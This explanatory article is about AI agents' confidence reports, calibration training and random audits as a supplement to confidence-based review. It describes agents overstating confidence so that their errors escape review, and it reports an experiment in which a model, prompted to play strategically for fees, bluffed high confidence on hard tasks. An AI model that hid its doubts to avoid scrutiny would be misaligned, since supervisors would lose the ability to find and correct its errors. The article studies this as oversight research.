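# Random audits as a check on AI agents that hide their uncertainty

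## Confidence-based review and the steps it leaves unchecked

People who use AI agents cannot read everything the agents do, so many rely on confidence-based review, in which a person or a second model checks only the parts of the work where the agent seems unsure. This saves a lot of labour when the agent seems unsure about the parts it gets wrong, but it misses errors the agent sounds sure about. Random audits, a proposed supplement, check parts of the work chosen at random, with a known probability that does not depend on what the agent reported.

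### Agents and the people who check them

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. An agent given a task takes a series of actions, each building on the results of earlier ones. A step is one such action or decision that someone could review on its own, such as a file edit, a database query or an email.

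Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Finished work also increased at a company that had committed itself to doubling its developers' output with AI tools. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. By April 2026, accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level.

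A person could still approve each action before the agent takes it, and Claude Code asked for this by default until August 2026, but many users turned the requests off. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

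Users who kept permission prompts on approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Since 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier checks each action instead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points to the 11% that the classifier missed and would like more independent confirmation of the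 company's safety results.

People have too little attention to review every step an agent takes, and their attention weakens when they try. *The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that human review of everything agents write is unworkable, because the queue grows with the agents' speed until reviewing becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent agent do the reviewing and that people step in only when agents flag uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

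### The threshold rule

Confidence-based review needs a confidence report, a measure of how likely the agent is to be right. The agent may state it in words or as a number, or a supervisor may compute it from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses both kinds of signal. The supervisor sets a threshold, and steps whose reported confidence falls below it are flagged for review. Unflagged steps go through without review.

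Where the threshold belongs depends on two costs, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out. Let p be the probability that a step is right, W the cost of letting a wrong step through, and L the cost of a review. Leaving the step alone costs (1 − p) × W on average, and reviewing it costs L. Review is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × W is greater than L, which is the same as

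p < 1 − L/W.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. At twenty times, it is 95%, and many more steps go to a reviewer.

The reasoning holds only if the agent's reports are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the steps it reports at 80% confidence are correct. A constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If an agent overstates its chances by 15 points and the threshold is 75%, reviewers see only the steps whose true chance of being right is below 60%. Steps between 60% and 75% go unreviewed, even though the supervisor's own costs justify reviewing them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overstatement more common than understatement in the models they tested.

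An agent whose confidence is well calibrated at each step can still give a misleading picture of its chance of finishing the whole task correctly, because its errors are not independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They write that the trouble with agents is that mistakes occur "early, confidently, and irreversibly". An unreviewed wrong assumption at step 3 can spoil the forty steps that depend on it.

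Still, the rule can work well. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to propose each action in simulated household tasks and grid mazes, and computed the model's uncertainty from its output probabilities. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a larger, more expensive model made the decision instead. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the results of using the large model throughout. The uncertainty scores were useful but imprecise. In a sample of 2,411 steps, 856 of which another model had judged to be wrong, the best score was higher for the wrong step in about 71% of pairings of a wrong step with a right one.

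Claude Code follows a looser version of the rule when it stops to ask. Across 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clear up a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic sees this pattern as a sign of some calibration but warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments". Counting its questions can't show whether it is, because the count leaves out the steps where Claude should have asked but carried on.

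Some versions of the rule add triggers besides low confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate when its confidence is low, when an action is irreversible or when the cost exceeds a budget. The added triggers catch some confident mistakes, probably including the worst ones, but they apply to few steps. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Review of ordinary steps still depends on the confidence the agent reports.

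### An agent that stops admitting doubt

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and gets 200 of them wrong. When it reports honestly, it flags 1,000 steps, which contain 150 of the errors. If reviewers catch every error in the steps they check, they find 75% of the errors by reading a tenth of the work. If they checked 1,000 steps at random instead, they would find about 20 errors.

Now suppose the same agent begins to suppress its uncertainty by reporting more confidence than its own information supports. It still gets 200 steps wrong, but it now flags only 200 steps, 20 of which are wrong. The other 180 errors are confident errors, meaning wrong steps that nobody reviews because the agent reported high confidence in them.

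| | Honest reports | Suppressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors among flagged steps | 150 (15%) | 20 (10%) |
| Unflagged steps | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Errors among unflagged steps | 50 (0.6%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| Share of all errors caught | 75% | 10% |

A supervisor who sees only the flagged steps has reason to think the agent has improved. Reviewers read four fifths fewer steps than before and find 20 errors instead of 150, and the error rate in the steps they read has fallen from 15% to 10%. An agent that had really improved could produce the same figures. The supervisor could tell the difference from the number of errors among the unflagged steps, which has more than tripled, but confidence-based review doesn't measure it.

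Anyone can count confident errors on a test set with known answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, counts errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more separately, because a confidence threshold sends only the errors made at lower confidence to review. A low count can mislead, since a model that is rarely confident will make few confident errors, but most of its work will still need review. In real use there is no answer key, so the only way to learn whether an unflagged step was right is to check it.

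Real reviewers miss some errors, as did the testers who approved dangerous commands. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong step sees that it is wrong. If d is 0.8, the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 8%, rather than from 75% to 10% with perfect reviewers. A lower d reduces both percentages but doesn't change the ratio between them.

### Where confident errors come from

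Even the honest agent let 50 errors past the threshold rule, because bad information left it unaware that it was wrong on those steps. Its confidence reports accurately reflected the information it had.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which this is likely to happen. It took programming and database tasks that strong models can usually solve, removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each, and let the agent ask a simulated human for them. One database question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. An agent that picks a cut-off without asking produces a tidy query that returns the wrong count. In the programming tasks, four frontier models of early 2026 obtained only 23% to 36% of the missing or conflicting details by asking. They solved at least two thirds of these tasks when given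 every detail, but about a tenth at best when they had to notice the gaps themselves. In some failures the agent held a wrong belief and showed no sign of having noticed a gap, but in others it had detected its uncertainty and went wrong anyway.

Training can also teach an agent to sound sure. Trinh and colleagues point out that most agent benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. Under that kind of scoring, guessing confidently becomes a habit, whether or not anything depends on the particular report. An agent may also sound sure because it gains by doing so. If flagging uncertainty brings delay, extra scrutiny or a lower rating, an agent that pursues speed or ratings has a reason to keep its doubts out of its reports, and that reason is stronger when the consequences are larger.

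In the example, 50 of the 180 confident errors come from ignorance. On the other 130, the agent had grounds for doubt but did not report them, from habit or for gain. Better training may cure the habit, and changing what happens when the agent flags a step may remove the gain. Neither directly addresses honest mistakes, because the agent already reported those steps candidly. To find these mistakes, someone has to check steps that the agent did not flag.

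### Adding a check that ignores the report

The proposal is to keep reviewing the flagged steps and also review a random sample of the confident ones. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives about the simplest version, which is to audit every decision below the confidence threshold and "spot-check" each of the others with a small, known probability. That probability is the audit rate, a.

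If a is 5% in the example, reviewers check about 450 of the 9,000 unflagged steps while the agent reports honestly, and can expect to find two or three errors. Each unflagged step had a one in twenty chance of being checked, so each error found represents about twenty, which gives an estimate of 50 errors among the unflagged steps. Once the agent suppresses its uncertainty, reviewers check about 490 steps and can expect to find nine errors, for an estimate of 180. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so one batch gives only a rough figure. Still, a supervisor who thought the agent was doing well now has evidence that something is wrong.

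The spot-checks correct only nine of the 180 errors and take more reviews than the flagged steps did. They are useful because they measure what the threshold missed, and because an agent can no longer count on a confident report to keep a step from being reviewed. Gibbs and colleagues use this measurement to control the share of all errors that escape audit (25% and 90% in the example, before any spot-checks). In their basic method, each error found by a spot-check raises the threshold, so more steps go to a reviewer. Their guarantee on that share does not require calibrated confidence scores, but it does assume, as the example does, that an auditor corrects every error in the steps they review.

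Practical advice for people who run programming agents supports the same conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment, comparing human verdicts with those of the automatic monitor, and recalibrating whenever the agents, tools or workload change significantly.

Random selection doesn't use any information about where the errors are, so the proposal adds a check that looks for them in the work itself, regardless of how confident the agent claims to be. This might be an automatic test or a trusted monitor, which is a second model or tool that the supervisor considers reliable. AI safety researchers have proposed both kinds of check for models that may be deceptive. The theory of random audits comes largely from accounting and inspection, where people have long had to decide how far to believe what taxpayers, companies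 and factories report about themselves.

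## How training makes agents surer than they should be

An AI agent can overstate its confidence even when it has nothing to gain at the time. The tests used to train it gave credit for lucky guesses but none for admitting doubt, and the habit of sounding sure carries over into its work. Taxpayers who misreport their income, by contrast, usually do it for money.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

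Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher however small p is. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that the model doesn't know. Any date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that admits it doesn't know. The research paper behind that article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

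A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, while abstaining still earns 0. Guessing now pays only when

p > L/(1 + L).

The break-even point, the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining, is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, a model scores best by abstaining when its confidence is below 75%. A supervisor would want a review below the same threshold if an error cost four times as much as the review. Ordinary benchmarks have no penalty, so their break-even point is zero.

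OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show their scores, calculated with and without a penalty.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

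By accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the way benchmarks are scored influences what they build. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a test for programming agents in which a proposed fix either passes the project's tests or fails them. An agent that stops and says it isn't sure about the fix scores the same as one that submits nonsense. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much any company's training responds to them.

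In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard.

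The researchers also ran the models without the safeguard and told them in each question how the scoring worked. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. Evidently, telling models about a penalty at test time doesn't undo what they learned in earlier training.

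Some confident falsehoods start before grading, when models learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. This stage leaves them with errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no mistakes. The same paper estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading then affects whether the model admits that it doesn't know a birthday or makes one up.

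### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. This right-or-wrong grading changes the model directly, without a developer choosing between scores.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and barely varied between answers after training. Its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 49% to 60%, so some of the extra confidence was deserved.

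Calibration improved by one measure and worsened by another. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. It fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the model was right more often. A second measure, which covers only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

For confidence-based review, it matters more whether the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, because a threshold can only separate steps whose confidence differs. The model did this less well after training. When confidence was computed from its output probabilities, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one in about 80% of pairs before training and 75% after. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the figure fell from 61% to 53%, where chance would give 50%.

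Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to a reward that gives a model no credit for keeping some probability on alternative answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten. Training strengthens whatever it did in those seven, and the reward is highest when the model gives one right answer every time. A model trained towards that point puts nearly all its probability on a single answer, even on unfamiliar problems where that answer is wrong.

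Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. After training with a reward based only on whether its answers were right, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.37, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that reported 100% confidence on every question would produce the same figures, and no confidence threshold could separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

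The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning. Its calibration error on these questions was 0.53, since it was right only 40% of the time. The effect of the training is easier to see on six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Scoring the confidence report

If rewarding only the answer makes the confidence report unreliable, an obvious remedy is to reward the report too. The model gives a probability, q, that its answer is right, and training scores q against the outcome. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, gives a penalty of (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that reports 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

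If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report, so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, the honest probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the plain distance between q and a, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q, and its best report would be 100%.

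Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest report, q = p, gets the highest average, p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, an honest report gets 0.36 on average and a report of 100% gets 0.20, whereas a reward based only on correctness averages 0.60 for either.

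In the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was only one percentage point lower, at 62%. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer now had the higher confidence 69% of the time. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also asked the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

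The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On the six other question sets, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, which was lower than the 0.46 from ordinary training but seven times its error on HotpotQA.

The reward must still include a point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right loses p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.24 when p is 60%. It would lose nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learn to do this. The researchers trained small open models under a range of reward schemes, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero with the Brier penalty alone.

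Doubling the weight of the penalty in the combined reward lets a model gain by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong, because an honest answer then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy dropped from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the single weight that RLCR uses, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training and the reports were well calibrated. Of the schemes on the spectrum that Tan and colleagues compared, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

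Researchers disagree about whether training for calibration lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 40% after ordinary training that also asked for a stated confidence. Across all five benchmarks, though, the gap was only about one percentage point. Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the text of the answer and the confidence reward only to the reported number. It had an average accuracy of 61% and a calibration error of 0.13, so a small model can apparently be both accurate and well calibrated on mathematics.

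The proof that honesty is the best policy assumes that someone with an answer key scores every answer, and that the agent's report affects nothing except that score. Both conditions hold in these experiments. But when an agent is at work, most of its steps are never scored, and its report determines whether anyone looks at them.

The incentive to be exact is also weak near a threshold. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right and the threshold for avoiding review is 75%. Reporting 75% instead of 70% lowers its average RLCR reward by only 0.0025, so the agent does better by overstating its confidence if avoiding review is worth more than that to it.

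### Agents judging finished work

The experiments so far used questions with short answers. Agents do longer tasks, and an overseer often wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could predict this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks that need changes to about four files on average. One copy of each model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests.

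Each model made one estimate before the work began and another after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a third version, it was told to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate. "Separation" in the table is the share of pairings in which a successful patch got a higher estimate than a failed one.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
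| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Separation before the work | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Separation after reading the patch | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Separation after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

All the estimates were far too high. If a supervisor had set the threshold at 70% and asked for an ordinary review of each patch, 72% of the failed patches would have gone through without a human looking at them. The separation figures are a more serious problem because they are so close to 50%, the score expected from a coin toss. They are also imprecise, since there were only 100 tasks, and the plausible range for GPT-5.2-Codex after reading the patch is 46% to 70%.

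Seeing the patch didn't help the agents tell success from failure, and may have made them worse at it. The differences were too small to be statistically significant for any one model, but they went the same way in all three. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After reading a tidy patch it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code draws attention away from how hard the task is.

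The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A supervisor who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would therefore have been about as likely to stop a good run as a bad one. At the three-quarter mark, Claude's average estimate was 17%, lower than its actual success rate.

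When reviewers looked for bugs, the share of failed patches they had rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45% across the experiment, while the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later part of the program would still leave out the new field.

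Models differed in how much they learned from reviewing patches for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, and a supervisor could get the same effect with a simple correction. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, as a reviewer who had found real problems would, though neither result was statistically significant.

Asking several models didn't solve the problem. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the instructions asked them to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were right.

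### Confidence as a trigger for a question

An agent that is unsure what its user wants could ask the user instead of sending the step to a reviewer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether reported uncertainty can trigger such questions. The tasks came from a simulated web shop and a simulated household, and half of them lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or the place to put a mug. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request seemed from 0 to 1, and it had instructions to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above.

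Results for the five models varied widely. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the tasks in which it asked were incomplete. In the shop, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of the tasks in which it asked were complete. GLM-4.7, an open model, asked about 61% of the incomplete requests in the household and 83% in the shop.

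Small changes to the threshold could also have large effects. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. A supervisor can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how a given model uses the scale on a given kind of work.

On average, agents asked better questions when they reported separately on how clear the request was than when they gave a single confidence number. That number can be low because the task is hard or because the instructions are vague, and only vague instructions are a reason to ask the user a question. The confidence number was also generally too high. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks in the study, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

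The extra reporting may make agents less successful at their tasks. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the separate report, and Matsnev suggests that judging the request took effort the agents needed for the task. Each combination of model, method and benchmark ran only once, on 100 tasks, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

Confidence can still be a useful trigger. Piatrashyn and colleagues' uncertainty scores were good enough to decide which steps in household tasks and mazes to hand to a larger model. But good results on one kind of work are weak evidence about another, and the programming results are much worse.

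### What better calibration would repair

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment gained nothing by giving high estimates, because nobody used the estimates to decide which patches to review. They still gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. An agent can therefore have a large blind spot without strategically inflating its estimates. The size of the blind spot in everyday use is harder to judge, because the tasks were difficult and the models date from around the end of 2025. Newer agents succeed more often, which by itself brings their success rates closer to high estimates, even if those estimates are no better at identifying failures.

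Estimates that are uniformly too high are easy to correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the researchers fitted a curve that converts the model's estimates into observed success rates, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates were hardly higher for good patches than for bad ones, so the corrected ones would mostly sit near the average of 35%. If reviewers read every patch with an estimate below 75%, they would have to read almost all of them. This would be safer than trusting the original estimates, but it would save little work unless the estimates also separated good patches from bad ones. RLCR's results suggest that training can improve this separation, at least for short answers.

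In the earlier example, the agent that suppressed its uncertainty had reason to doubt 130 of its confident errors. If it hid those doubts purely out of habit, better calibration could bring all 130 back below the threshold. If it hid them because it gained by avoiding review, training on scored questions might not change what it reports at work.

The 50 errors that came from ignorance would remain either way, but a well-calibrated agent would tell the supervisor roughly how many to expect. Its average confidence on the 9,000 unflagged steps would be about 99.4%, which implies around 50 errors. That estimate would be useful only if the calibration were very precise on the work in question. If the average were one percentage point too high, there would be 90 more errors than the reports implied. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 21 points.

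## When agents gain by overstating their confidence

Better calibration gives an agent a more accurate sense of when it is likely to fail, but this helps a supervisor only if the agent is willing to report its doubts. From a confident error alone, the supervisor cannot tell whether the agent was unable to recognise its uncertainty or unwilling to report it.

### A fee for being chosen

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) isolates an agent's willingness to report its confidence honestly by studying one that always knows its true chance of success but has a reason to misreport it. For each of a series of tasks, a user can do the task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent a fee to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before she decides, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports either high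 or low confidence.

In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it herself is valued at 0.50, and the fee for delegating it is 0.10. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. The user therefore nets 0.50 by doing a task herself. Delegating nets her an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. If she could trust the agent's reports, she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

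She doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. She also doesn't know how able it is. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. She learns about the agent from its reports and results, but she sees results only on the tasks she delegates. If she decides the agent isn't worth using, all she can do is stop using it.

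Honest reporting is not stable under these rules. Suppose the user expects every agent, even a strategic one, to tell the truth. She then takes a high report as proof that the task is easy. Agents fail at 15% of easy tasks, so when an agent fails after a high report, she blames bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails, as it usually will. Telling the truth would earn it nothing in that round. Strategic agents would all bluff, and the user's expectation would be wrong. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game (an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone).

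Once the user allows for bluffing, a failure does damage the agent's reputation. Let δ be the weight that the agent puts on this round's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. If one failure would end the user's trust, bluffing on a hard task gains the agent δ × 0.10 now, but it has an 85% chance of losing (1 − δ) × 0.10 later. Bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. But if the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. A user who trusts the agent more is readier to blame bad luck, and this gives the agent more room to bluff.

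An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, since a task that the user keeps can't add a failure to the agent's record. In equilibrium, agents do this only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

### How a language model played it

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent in the first round of the game. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, explained the fees and told it to maximise its total payoff. They also told it that it was "strategic" and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each.

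The model had information that its chance of success on hard tasks was only 15%, but it reported high confidence on 56% of them. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98% of easy tasks.

In the cases where theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on only about 72% of them. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing suggest why. They implied that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time, when in fact she always would, and they undervalued the next round when the agent's reputation was secure. When these payoffs favoured one report, the model chose it 95% of the time. A model that understood the user better might therefore bluff more.

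The bluffing rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% (the main figure) to 86% across five versions. These results show that a model will misreport a probability it knows when a prompt tells it to act as a strategic agent playing for fees. They are weaker evidence that a model would take up that aim without the prompt.

A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question both in response to a plain request for an answer and a confidence level, and as a player in the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

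| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers, so the model inflated its reports less than the doubling suggests. The researchers couldn't identify why the game lowered accuracy. The inflation is clearer on questions where the model had given itself less than a 60% chance of being right after the plain request. In the game, it reported 60% or more on 65% of them.

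The game also made a confidence threshold less useful. If a supervisor had reviewed only answers with reported confidence below 90%, 13% of the unreviewed answers would have been wrong after the plain request and 26% in the game. More than half of the confidence reports in the game were exactly 100%.

### What a sceptical user can recover

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much the bluffing measured in the first experiment would hurt a perfectly rational user who took the reports at face value. They defined the gains from delegation as how much better off the user is with an honest agent than with no agent. The bluffing eliminated 68% of those gains. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest.

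Knowing how often an agent bluffs may not help the user. For example, an able agent might find 80 of 100 tasks easy. If it reports honestly, the user delegates those 80 and gains 0.25 on each compared with working alone, or 20 in total. If it also reports high confidence on 11 of the 20 hard tasks, she loses 0.45 on each of those, or about 5 in total. Even if she knows the bluffing rate, she can't tell which 11 of the 91 high-confidence reports are bluffs. The average success rate on those 91 tasks is still about 77%, so she does better to accept all the reports, and the loss that comes with them, than to refuse them all.

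Scepticism helps more with an agent that often faces tasks beyond its ability, because the user can refuse to delegate anything to it. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would be worse off than with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the gains. These figures come from calculations with a simulated user, and real people might trust an agent for a longer or shorter time than she does.

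### Whether models have doubts to hide

The first experiment gave the agent its probability of success, but an agent doing real work has to estimate this itself. If nothing in its processing distinguishes the steps it will get wrong from those it will get right, it has no uncertainty to hide.

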